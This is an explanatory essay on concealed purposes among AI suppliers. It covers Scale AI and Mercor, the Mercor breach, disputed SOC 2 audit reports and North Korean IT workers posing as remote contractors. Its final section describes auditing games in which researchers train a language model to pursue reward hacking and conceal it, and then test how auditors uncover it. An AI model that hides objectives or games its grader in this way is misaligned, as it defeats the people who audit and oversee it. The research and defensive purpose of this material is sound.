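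An overseer could easily add disguised cases to a batch of model transcripts, but would find it much harder to use them with an embedded evaluator, who can ask the developer's staff whether an incident happened. A skilled evaluator with a hidden purpose might also recognise the simulated cases and judge them fairly. To make the cases harder to recognise, the overseer could reuse real incidents from other developers, with the names removed, once investigators had established what went wrong.

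## Scale AI and Mercor: data contractors that serve rival developers

The independence rules for auditors don't cover the companies that supply training data, and the largest of these work for several rival developers at once. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplied Meta and many of its competitors. Anything Scale had told its other clients about its ownership was now out of date, even though it had not hidden anything from them.

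### What a data order reveals

Scale began by matching freelance workers with small online jobs such as labelling images. It later moved into language models and, according to Fortune (2025), claimed to serve "every leading large language model", including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Its younger rival Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers to help train models.

An order for this work consists mainly of prompts, which are the tasks a developer wants its model to handle, and grading rules, which the experts use to judge which answers are better. The developer then trains the model towards answers that score well, so the rules come close to a written description of the behaviour it wants.

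Suppose a developer orders 20,000 tasks, due by March, in which a model must find errors in company tax returns. The grading rules penalize a confident wrong answer more than an admission of doubt. The supplier can infer that the next model is meant for accountants, that the current one probably gives wrong answers confidently, and roughly when training will start. A rival with the same information could order similar tasks and skip the experiments that showed such tasks were worth buying.

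A supplier with several clients can also compare their orders. Even an honest supplier will use some of what it learns, such as by recruiting accountants before the next order arrives. It is hard to say exactly when this becomes a misuse of a client's plans.

Mercor keeps its workers "in the dark about whose AI they're even training", according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. This secrecy limits the information a worker can sell, although a model's style may reveal its maker. It also prevents workers from declaring a conflict of interest, because someone with a second job at Google can't know that a task comes from OpenAI. It doesn't restrict Mercor's managers, who know which client placed each order.

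### Meta's stake in Scale

Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, which carries no voting rights. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" unit but kept his seat on Scale's board (Nguyen, *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*, 2025). A small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to go with him (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025).

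Before the deal, Scale's owners would only have lost business if a client's plans leaked, but Meta, which now owns nearly half the company, might gain from a leak. As an invented example, suppose Scale makes $20 million a year in profit from serving OpenAI, so that Meta's share is worth $9.8 million. If OpenAI's training plans would save Meta $100 million in research, Meta would come out ahead even if Scale lost OpenAI as a client. Scale's managers and other owners would be worse off, which gives them a reason to resist. There is no public evidence that anyone at Scale or Meta acted on such an incentive.

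Scale answered its clients' questions on 18 June in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). The company said that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information. It said that it isolates each customer's data, and that Wang would take no part in daily operations and would have to keep customers' information confidential. Scale's conflict rules also provide for directors to recuse themselves from discussions in which they have a competing interest.

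These are sensible information barriers, and evaluators use similar ones between clients. But Wang had run Scale until that month and presumably knew a good deal about what its clients were buying. Recusal would only keep new information from him. A client that had placed a large order in May would have had more reason to worry than one whose last order was a year old.

On 16 June, Fortune (2025) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI were looking to distance themselves from Scale, while OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI would keep working with it. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. A spokesperson said OpenAI had begun doing so before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data.

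Friar may have been describing work that was already winding down, or OpenAI may have changed its mind and preferred a less pointed explanation. Either way, OpenAI's departure is only weak evidence that the deal drove clients away. Google's departure is better evidence because it came without a competing explanation, though early accounts of it were unconfirmed. Neither departure shows that Scale leaked anything.

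### Scale's lawsuit against Mercor

In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor in San Francisco federal court, accusing it of stealing trade secrets to attract new business (Claims Journal, 2025). Scale alleged that Eugene Ling, who had managed its client relationships, copied more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. It also alleged that Ling met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working at Scale.

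Scale also sued Ling, who had joined Mercor the month before, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Scale claims in its complaint that Mercor hired him hoping to win more work from a firm Scale calls "Customer A", The National (2025) reports. Mercor co-founder Surya Midha said the company was investigating, and that it had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in Scale's secrets.

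Scale's claims are still best treated as allegations. The coverage on Law360's case page, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), dates from the filing and includes no ruling or settlement.

If Scale is right about the downloads, it should be able to tell from its logs which files Ling copied and when, but not whether Mercor asked for the files or used them. To determine that, a court would need the messages between Ling and Mercor and the access history of his Drive. The case would be much stronger if someone at Mercor opened the files shortly before pitching to Customer A. If only Ling ever opened them, he may have acted alone, or just kept copies of his old work.

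Customer A had a stake in this dispute because Scale's strategy for serving a client is likely to contain the client's plans. An employee who took that strategy could also have taken Customer A's plans, however well Customer A had protected its own files.

### The Mercor breach

In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach that may have exposed company and user data. Fortune (2026) connects the breach to an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that links applications to AI services, and Mercor confirmed the connection. The attackers had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM through other software it depended on, and the code exposed passwords and access keys. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the number of affected organisations at more than 2,500.

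It is less clear what the attackers took from Mercor. Fortune said reports that they had obtained clients' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. According to Futurism, a sample of the allegedly stolen data referred to Slack messages and to videos of workers talking with Mercor's AI systems. Futurism concluded that clients' sensitive information was "very likely" exposed. That is plausible, but the sample doesn't show whose projects were in it.

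Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). By 23 April, Mercor also faced at least seven class-action suits over its contractors' personal data, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor said it strongly disputed the suits' "speculative claims".

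The breach doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to Mercor's business. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor was then discussing an investment at twice its valuation of the previous October.

The attackers had the concealed purpose here, and Mercor appears to have been one of their victims. For a client, the result could be much the same as if Mercor had sold the client's secrets, and full disclosure of Mercor's owners and interests would not have helped.

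Reports at the time also connected LiteLLM to Delve, a company that helps businesses obtain security certificates. This link is less firmly established than Mercor's link to LiteLLM. Even if LiteLLM's makers got their certificates through Delve, that would explain little about the attack, because the attackers came in through a component from elsewhere, which an honest auditor could easily have missed. The accusations against Delve are relevant more broadly because data contractors use the same kinds of certificates to reassure clients. Scale cited two of them, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, in its June 2025 statement. There is no suggestion that Scale used Delve.

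### Delve and the repeated audit text

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion of a company's security. The company describes its systems and protections, and the accountant designs the tests, carries them out and writes the conclusions. Delve sells software that gathers the evidence, and outside audit firms sign the reports. A Type II report covers how well the protections worked over a period, which was three months for Delve's clients.

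In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) compared 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, that had leaked through a spreadsheet. One sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of them, and another with a grammatical mistake in 492.

That overlap alone proves little. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that reports naturally overlap because clients adopt the same standard protections, and that the templates come from the auditors. This is a fair explanation for repeated descriptions of passwords and firewalls.

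It is a poor explanation for repeated findings of fact. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the client's response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same missing verb. All 259 also stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff and had lost no customers. Even on the generous assumption that 95% of companies lose no customers in three months, the chance that all 259 lose none is 0.95^259, or about one in 600,000, if each company's losses are independent of the others'.

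Some drafts contained test results and a final opinion before the client had supplied a description of itself. In one draft that included the auditor's conclusion, someone had entered the company's name as "g". deepdelver argues that no auditor could have examined anything by then.

Delve denies producing fake reports. It says it provides a draft for customers to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the protections independently and issue the final report. On that account, the drafts' conclusions were only placeholders. deepdelver replies that the final report for a company called Ziina matched its draft except for the auditor's digital signature, and that other clients' reports show the same pattern.

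It is believable that an auditor did every test and found nothing to change at one company, but much less so at hundreds. deepdelver also says their own employer passed a check under HIPAA, the US law on health data, although some of its laptops had no disk encryption. The auditors' working papers would be the best evidence. If the audits were real, the papers should contain dated notes, samples of evidence and questions to clients, and these should differ between companies.

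Delve's chief executive later apologised for falling short of the company's standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* (Kaushik), he offered free repeat audits and halted all automation that touched the auditors' work. He also accused the source of the leak of buying Delve's service under false pretences, stealing data and running a smear campaign. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described as "parting ways" (The Tech, 2026).

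If Kaushik is right, the accuser also had a hidden second objective, having become a customer to collect damaging material. That would be a good reason to check the files for tampering. But Kaushik himself describes the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's, and a hostile motive can't explain why 259 reports contain the same findings.

If deepdelver is right, Delve and some of its auditors were selling passing results as independent checks, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. A customer with a single report would have had little chance of noticing, because the pattern is visible only across many reports and companies usually share theirs in confidence. A large buyer that collects reports from hundreds of suppliers could have found the pattern much sooner by comparing the auditors' findings and ignoring the standard descriptions.

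### What a client can put in the contract

An ownership-change clause requires a supplier to tell its clients when its owners change, and lets the clients pause work, recover their data or leave without a penalty. A clause that applied only when someone gained control of the supplier might not have covered Meta's deal with Scale AI, because Meta took less than half of the shares and no votes. A better clause would cover any stake above, say, 5% held by a client's competitor, as well as board seats, large loans and senior staff who leave for a competitor. It could also cover executives' private investments. In July 2026, for example, Mercor bought Deeptune, an AI-training start-up in which Mercor's chief executive had invested.

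Buyers and sellers often have to keep a deal secret until they sign it, so a client may not get advance notice. The clause can instead stop new work from going to the supplier once the deal is announced, starting that day. Information the supplier already has is harder to recover. The supplier can delete files, but the client has to trust that no copies remain, and people will remember what they read.

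A dishonest supplier could ignore the clause and hide its owner. Starks (2026), in *Phone-hacking company that won U.S. security agency contracts hid Russian ownership*, reports that US prosecutors have charged two leaders of Oxygen Forensics with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, alleging that the company concealed its Russian ownership and won millions of dollars in government contracts. The charges are unproven, but they show why a client should have the right to see the share register and trace the people behind any holding companies.

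Audit rights let a client inspect a supplier instead of relying on a certificate. To be useful, they should extend to subcontractors and to the working papers of whoever issued the supplier's certificates. Because the client has no agreement with the subcontractors, its contract with the supplier must require the supplier to obtain the same rights from them.

Even these rights would not have covered everyone involved in the Mercor breach. Free software usually comes with no promise of access to its developers, let alone to whoever wrote each component inside it. A client could instead require its supplier to list the software that handles the client's data and to wait before installing updates, so that others have time to discover malicious code. But waiting would also delay updates that fix dangerous flaws.

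Splitting a task among suppliers limits what any one of them can reveal. One might write tax questions, another grade the answers, and a third handle an unrelated subject. But splitting also raises the chance that at least one supplier leaks. If each of four suppliers has a 5% chance of leaking, that chance is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The chance that all four leak, exposing the whole plan, is only 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. That figure assumes the leaks are independent, and it would be far too low if all four used the same compromised software. Splitting may also make the work worse, because people write better questions when they know how the answers will be graded.

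Access logs work best when the supplier's staff work on the client's own systems, because the client then keeps the record and can block a bulk download. A supplier that records too much gives thieves more to steal. Plaintiffs suing Mercor allege that the breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers, and such screenshots could easily show a client's prompts.

### Marking each supplier's copy

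When several suppliers need the same instructions, a client can give each a slightly different copy. For example, in the sentence "Begin with the total, check each large item, and write a short reply," the client can replace "begin" with "start", "large" with "big" and "reply" with "answer" without changing the meaning. Making or skipping each replacement gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, enough for eight suppliers.

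| Supplier | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | begin | large | reply |
| 2 | begin | large | answer |
| 3 | begin | big | reply |
| 4 | begin | big | answer |
| 5 | start | large | reply |
| 6 | start | large | answer |
| 7 | start | big | reply |
| 8 | start | big | answer |

If a copy with "start", "large" and "answer" turns up at a rival, it came from supplier 6. The client must keep the list of versions secret and make sure nobody edits the copies on the way.

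Two suppliers who compare copies can defeat this. The copies held by suppliers 1 and 4 differ in the second and third choices. By taking "large" from one and "answer" from the other, they can produce supplier 2's copy. Suppliers 1 and 8 have copies that differ in all three places, so they can produce any supplier's copy. Of the 28 possible pairs of suppliers, 16 have copies that differ in at least two places and could frame an innocent supplier.

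Colluding suppliers could also remove the marks by choosing a third word wherever their copies differ. Suppliers 1 and 8 would erase every mark because their copies differ in every choice. Suppliers 1 and 2 differ only in the last choice, and they can't detect marks that their copies share, so they would leave "begin" and "large" in place. Together, those two words identify the pair.

A client can exploit this by using many more marks than it needs to tell the suppliers apart. Suppose it randomly chooses between two wordings in 40 places for each supplier's copy. Two colluders will have the same wording in about 20 places and won't know to change it. However they mix the other 20, at least one of them will match the leaked copy in 30 or more of the 40 places. An innocent supplier would match in about 20, and would reach 30 only about once in 900 times. If the colluders remove every mark they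 can see, 20 remain, and an innocent supplier would match all of those about once in a million times.

A language model can rewrite the whole document in seconds, which would destroy even 40 marks. Marks in the wording are also useless if someone describes the client's plans over the phone, or if a rival trains on the stolen data and never shows anyone the text. If the client has split the work among suppliers, it may not need marks, because only one supplier had each part.

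A matching copy identifies the supplier it came from, but not who took it or why. If marked instructions from the Mercor breach appeared at a rival developer, the marks would correctly identify Mercor as the source, but a client who checked nothing else would blame Mercor for a theft it had suffered. The client would still need the access logs to tell whether an employee had copied the file or an intruder had used a stolen key.

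## North Korean IT workers: remote contractors under false identities

An access log that shows which worker copied a file is useful only if the worker is who the company thinks they are. According to US prosecutors, North Korea has sent thousands of skilled IT workers to get remote jobs under other people's names. They usually do the work they are hired for, but they hide their nationality and pass their wages to a government under international sanctions. In most of the earlier cases, a hidden purpose was only a possibility, but in this one several people who helped conceal it have pleaded guilty.

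### How the scheme works

Security researchers at IBM X-Force and Flare studied how the workers are recruited and given false identities. According to Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026), recruiters describe the job as a position at an early-stage start-up and select candidates for English and technical skill. Facilitators then give each new worker an identity, an edited photograph and a work history that suits the region where the worker claims to live. The worker's main task is to get hired by outside companies.

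An employer that hires a remote worker usually mails a laptop to the worker's home. The FBI (2025) describes helpers in the United States who receive these laptops, connect them to the internet and set them up so someone abroad can control them. A home that hosts many such machines is called a laptop farm. Helpers also open bank accounts, attend online interviews and create front companies, and some don't know whom they are helping.

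Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm for North Korean IT workers at her home in Arizona. She pleaded guilty to charges of fraud, identity theft and money laundering, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that she helped the workers get jobs at 309 US companies, and that the scheme also defrauded two foreign businesses. The workers used identities stolen from 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea. Federal agents seized more than 90 laptops from her home, where she kept notes on which company and identity went with each one. She had shipped another 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

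Chapman's own share was about 1% of the total. The judge ordered her to pay $176,850, which Fortune (2025) says is what she charged the workers.

The workers used 68 stolen identities at 309 companies, an average of between four and five employers per identity. An individual employer couldn't see this, but much of the income was reported to the tax authorities under the victims' names, so government records probably showed some people earning wages from several companies at once. A victim might also have noticed the unfamiliar income. The FBI now suggests that people lock their identity in E-Verify, a government system that employers use to check whether someone has the right to work.

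### When wages are not the only purpose

Conant and Tilley (2025) work for Okta, which sells login and identity software. In *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, they call wages the workers' primary objective. An earlier Okta summary described espionage and extortion as outliers, but by September 2025 Conant and Tilley were citing numerous reports of both data theft and extortion against employers that had moved to dismiss such workers.

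The best-documented theft was from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, an overseas member of a network that had placed workers at more than 100 US companies opened the contractor's files and stole export-controlled technical data. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes the theft and the sentences of two New Jersey men in the network, Kejia Wang (108 months) and Zhenxing Wang (92 months).

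In a separate indictment, US prosecutors accuse two North Koreans of stealing about $915,000 in cryptocurrency from their employers, one in Atlanta and one in Serbia. According to the Justice Department, one had worked for his employer for about nine months before the theft and the other for about fifteen. The Serbian company had also hired a third member of the group on the recommendation of the one already working there. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, a year of good service and a colleague's reference are both weak evidence of a worker's identity.

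The quality of the work is just as little help in identifying these workers. In *Presterade bäst på bolaget*, published by the Swedish site Realtid, Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group recalls telling a client that one of its employees was a North Korean operative. The client asked whether Google was completely sure, because the man was one of its best people. Examining his work, one of the five sources of evidence described at the start, would have cleared him.

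### Applicants, interviews and hires

Published figures on the scheme measure different things. *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025) reports that Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, says the company has blocked more than 1,800 attempts to get jobs there. The security company Okta counted interviews. CrowdStrike, another security company, counted cases in which the worker got the job, according to Tom's Hardware.

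| Stage | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Over 1,800 | Suspected applicants that Amazon stopped, April 2024 to December 2025 |
| First interview | Over 6,500 | Interviews that Conant and Tilley linked to about 130 identities, up to mid-2025 |
| Job | Over 320 | Incidents that CrowdStrike investigated in the year to June 2025 |
| Job | 309 | US companies in the Chapman case |
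| Job | Over 100 | US companies in the Wang case |

These numbers overlap and can't be added together. Only the two court cases rest on evidence that prosecutors had to be ready to defend.

Okta's figures are the hardest to check. Conant and Tilley estimate that at most 10% of the candidates progressed to a follow-up interview, and say they have less confidence in that figure than in the number of first interviews. According to The Record, Okta declined to explain how it compiled its data because it didn't want to tip off the workers. The original report linked the interviews to more than 5,000 companies, but a later Okta post gives the number as 500, which is probably a mistake.

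Estimates of the scheme's yearly income range from about $500 million, reported by IBM and Flare, to $800 million, cited by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The lower estimate is at least plausible, because it works out to between $50,000 and $167,000 per worker, based on the 3,000 to 10,000 workers that IBM and Flare report for 2023.

### AI companies as targets, and AI as a tool

Conant and Tilley found a marked increase in interviews at AI companies from mid-2023. They think the workers were mostly applying wherever there were vacancies, since AI companies were hiring quickly at the time. Realtid, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that AI and machine-learning roles have been particularly exposed. Both could be right, because a worker looking for a well-paid remote job would apply to many AI companies without any instruction to spy on them. Neither Okta nor the Justice Department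 names a leading AI developer as an employer of these workers, so the evidence about AI developers is mainly of attempts to get hired.

There is better evidence that the workers use AI. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) says that people it strongly suspects are North Korean have used real-time deepfake video in interviews. The Record reports that Okta also saw AI tools translating and transcribing conversations, which helped a few facilitators run many applicants at once. In 2026 the security firm Nisos infiltrated a cell that used a laptop farm in the United States and AI in its interviews (Mascellino, 2026, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*). The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports in *개발자 지원합니다”···알고보니 북한 IT 인력의 위장 취업* that another firm, Group-IB, found stores of forged documents, application templates and AI-written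 answers.

Anthropic (2025) examined how workers in the scheme used its Claude models. About 61% of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, and 10% was interview preparation. Roughly 80% of the activity was consistent with someone who already had a job. Anthropic concluded that the users could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude, and gave a simulated example in which a user asks what a smiley face means.

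That conclusion is hard to reconcile with IBM and Flare's account of an elite, specially trained workforce. Anthropic sees only what people ask Claude, and skilled programmers ask fewer revealing questions. Many honest programmers also now have a model write most of their code. Anthropic has good evidence that some of these workers are unskilled, but not that most are. Its statement that they held jobs at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting, not its own data.

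The workers may also divide the tasks. In *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) describes being invited into a cell's Slack workspaces and following a new recruit who had no technical skills. The cell had chosen her for her spoken English, to attend interviews and client meetings while others did the programming. Nobody has independently confirmed this one researcher's account, but it would explain how both descriptions of the workforce could be true.

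### Documents and interviews

An employer can first notice a false identity when reviewing the application. Background checks are weak at this stage because a stolen identity belongs to a real person, who may have a clean record and a genuine degree. The FBI recommends calling former employers and universities directly and comparing the applicant's photograph and contact details with those on the applicant's public profiles.

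Checking for details repeated across applications is better supported by evidence. The FBI has found the same phone numbers and email addresses on the résumés of supposedly different people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns*. Group-IB found personas with the same technical profile but different personal details. Honest applicants rarely share a phone number, unless a recruiter has put its own on every form. But a company needs many applications to spot repetition, so the method works better for Amazon or a job site than for a start-up with thirty candidates.

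For video interviews, the FBI suggests asking applicants to show an unobscured background, point the camera out of the window and answer questions about where they live. It also suggests asking them to wave a hand in front of their face, because this "may prompt a malfunction" in AI-generated video. The FBI gives no test results for these checks. The hand test relies on a flaw in 2025 video software that the software's makers have an incentive to fix, so passing it doesn't prove that the video is real.

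Comparing the person at the interview with the person who attends later meetings also helps. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which eleven governments issued together, warns that stand-ins increasingly attend interviews and sometimes meet employers in person. An in-person meeting therefore doesn't prove that the person who attended will do the work. Saved images from the interview would let a manager spot a substitution months later.

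### Wages and laptops

Court records best support checks on payments and deliveries, because the scheme has to move money and equipment through real accounts and addresses. Chapman received the wages of several supposed employees in her own accounts. The Wangs' shell companies, which had no staff or operations, took in millions of dollars from the employers. The 2026 alert lists as warning signs an account in someone else's name, frequent changes of bank details and requests for cryptocurrency.

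Each of these also has ordinary explanations. Couples share accounts, people change banks, and a contractor in a country with poor banking may prefer a transfer service. One employer might see nothing odd about a single payment to Chapman, but a bank or payroll company could see several unrelated people's wages arriving in the same place.

Deliveries can also reveal a laptop farm. In June 2025 the FBI searched 21 suspected farms and seized about 137 laptops, an average of six or seven per address. One laptop sent to a home is unremarkable, but seven from seven companies would give a courier reason to ask questions. The FBI tells employers to send equipment only to the address on the worker's identity documents, to ask for more proof if the worker wants it sent elsewhere, and to withhold access until the background check is finished. These measures would have hindered laptop farms, but they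 will also inconvenience many people who have recently moved.

### What the laptop reveals

A laptop's location is poor evidence of where the worker is, because a machine in Arizona has an Arizona internet address whoever controls it. Checking for remote control is more useful. In the Wang case, investigators recovered both laptops and remote-access hardware that connects to a laptop's keyboard and screen. A company that checks only for unauthorised programs could miss these devices. Remote control also has legitimate uses. People buy the same devices to use one keyboard with two computers, and IT departments use remote-control programs for support.

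According to HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025), Amazon first noticed one impostor through a barely perceptible delay in the keystroke data from a laptop. Distance makes some delay unavoidable, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the worker is 10,000 kilometres from the laptop, the screen image takes at least 100 milliseconds to reach them and their response to come back. A slow home connection could add as much, so the delay is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the worker is overseas.

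Amazon has described only one case of finding someone this way. Even if the physics is sound, no one can judge the method without also knowing how many honest employees had similar delays.

Amazon's larger figure comes from screening applicants. An AI model looks for inconsistencies and for links to nearly 200 "high-risk institutions", and people then verify the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*. The 1,800 are suspected but not confirmed North Koreans whom Amazon turned away, including some who applied through contractors. Amazon would rarely learn that it had rejected an honest applicant. ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* compares this total with one operative who got through, but that is only the one Amazon knows about, so the two figures don't give a success rate. Amazon also says attempts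 rose by 27% a quarter in 2025, a rate that would multiply them by 2.6 in a year, although better screening would also raise the count.

KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise fraud, announced in July 2024 that it had hired an impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, using a stolen American identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4's security software detected him when his new laptop started loading malware, and the company said he had not reached any of its data. The case fits Realtid's description of a fake employee at an American cybersecurity firm who tried to install malicious software.

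Ordinary malware detection, which companies run for other reasons, exposed the one confirmed hire at KnowBe4. It would not have caught someone who only wanted the salary.

Working patterns are the weakest evidence because they can have other explanations. The 2026 alert mentions accounts that stay logged in unusually long, implausible total hours, and signs that several people share one account. Night owls and parents of small children also work odd hours. Conant and Tilley point out that people who secretly hold several remote jobs look much like North Korean workers and also deceive their employers.

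### The cost to honest workers

Prosecutions show that these signs occur among the guilty, but not how often they occur among everyone else. Neither the FBI nor Okta publishes an error rate for its checks. The 2026 alert says only that several signs together mean there is "a possibility" of fraud.

Several signs together may amount to only one piece of evidence, like the overlapping checks in the opening calculation. An honest engineer in Nigeria who works for an American company might write English with some unusual phrases, take payment through a transfer service, connect through a VPN (which routes her traffic through another location) and work at night to match American hours. She would show four of the signs only because she lives abroad.

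The language check is particularly unfair. The alert lists unnatural phrasing as a warning sign, but also states that North Koreans can use language models to write convincingly. The check will therefore miss many impostors and still flag honest people whose own English sounds unnatural. Amazon's list of high-risk institutions could also flag many innocent people if it includes universities they attended or companies they worked for.

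US law bars employers from rejecting applicants because of their national origin, and from demanding extra proof of the right to work from people who seem foreign. But hiring a North Korean can breach sanctions, while a wrongly rejected applicant usually never learns the reason and so can't complain. This gives employers a strong incentive to reject anyone they have doubts about. I think the fairest safeguard is to give every remote hire the same identity check at the same stage, and to let people explain a discrepancy before they lose the job.

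Conant and Tilley recommend giving all new and temporary workers as little access as possible until they have completed their probation, and requiring a colleague to approve changes to code. Both measures would reduce what an impostor could steal, and employers can apply them without suspecting anyone. If a company has solid grounds for suspicion, it can suspend the worker's access while it arranges a further identity check. It makes sense to do this before raising the suspicion with the worker, because some workers have attempted extortion when employers moved to dismiss them.

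Recording keystrokes, saving images of faces and looking through someone's window are all intrusive, and the great majority of the people affected will be honest. The records are also dangerous to keep, because this scheme relies on stolen identities. The breach at Mercor led to lawsuits over its contractors' personal data. An employer could reduce the risk by recording that it checked a passport and deleting the copy, if the law allows.

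### Workers supplied by someone else

Most of these checks assume that the company using the worker also does the hiring. The FBI warns that companies that outsource IT work are more exposed because an intermediary recruits the workers. AI developers get much of their data and some of their code through intermediaries, and asking who owns the supplier won't reveal who does the work.

An honest agency may be careless. Okta recommends contracts that require continuing identity checks and give the client audit rights. It also recommends a separate named account for every worker. With shared logins, an agency could replace one worker with another without leaving a trace.

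An agency can also be part of the scheme. The FBI says helpers have set up front businesses that claim to offer short-term technical contractors. McKenzie believes that a US staffing firm's chief executive knowingly placed members of the cell with start-ups. If so, clients could not rely on that agency's assurances about its workers and would need to verify some of them themselves.

Checking the identities of a random sample of workers would be enough to make supplying impostors risky for an agency. Suppose the agency supplies 40 workers, 4 of whom are impostors, and the client checks 10 chosen at random. The chance that the sample misses all 4 is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%, so the client has about a 70% chance of selecting at least one. Finding one impostor would justify checking the other 30 workers. The client must also confirm that the people it checks are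 the ones doing the work, because a dishonest agency could send a stand-in to the identity check.

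## The auditing game: finding a hidden objective in a delivered model

A client that has confirmed its contractors' identities still has to decide whether to trust what they deliver. This is especially hard with a language model, because it consists of billions of numbers that no reviewer can read like code. Suppose a bank hires an outside firm to fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new examples). The firm says it used 6,000 conversations from the bank's help desk, but it may also have trained the model to favour one investment company's funds.

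A hidden objective in the model doesn't prove that the firm has a hidden purpose. The model might favour certain funds because the help desk's staff did, though nobody intended it to.

To learn how well a buyer could detect such an objective, researchers plant one themselves and see whether other people can find it.

### Four teams and one model

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores from the system that grades it without doing what its makers wanted. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams examined the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

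*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that failed could use the model only through an API, which let it send questions and receive answers. The teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data. This suggests that access matters, but one team is a tiny sample, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data.

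*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the study analysed eight auditing techniques. Auditors can search the training data, study the model's internals, or question the model.

Searching the training data is the simplest method to understand. An auditor who suspects that a model prefers certain funds looks for examples that would teach that preference. Semantic search matches passages by meaning, so it can find praise for a fund even where the word "recommend" never appears. The search is easier if the data describes the planted behaviour in words, a method of planting that AuditBench adapted from the 2025 game. A dishonest developer might include only examples of the behaviour, which are harder to recognise.

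An auditor studying a model's internals starts with its activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as AI regulation, so an unexpected one gives the auditor a lead. In an example from Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated auditor used such tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by testing the model.

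Asking the model directly rarely works if its developer has trained it to hide its objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that it never worked under realistic conditions in the 2025 game. Auditors therefore use indirect methods such as prefilling, in which they write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. They can also have the model write the user's next message, because a model that has learned to conceal something as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

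### Automated auditors

A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start fresh each time, so researchers can repeat a game to measure how often a method works.

Anthropic gave the 2025 game to an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. The agent found the objective 13% of the time. It often fixated on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Success depended mainly on data search and the tools for studying internals. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

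AuditBench covers many more cases, with 56 models made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a foreign-controlled developer might want. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

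| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages that the model writes itself, prompted by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
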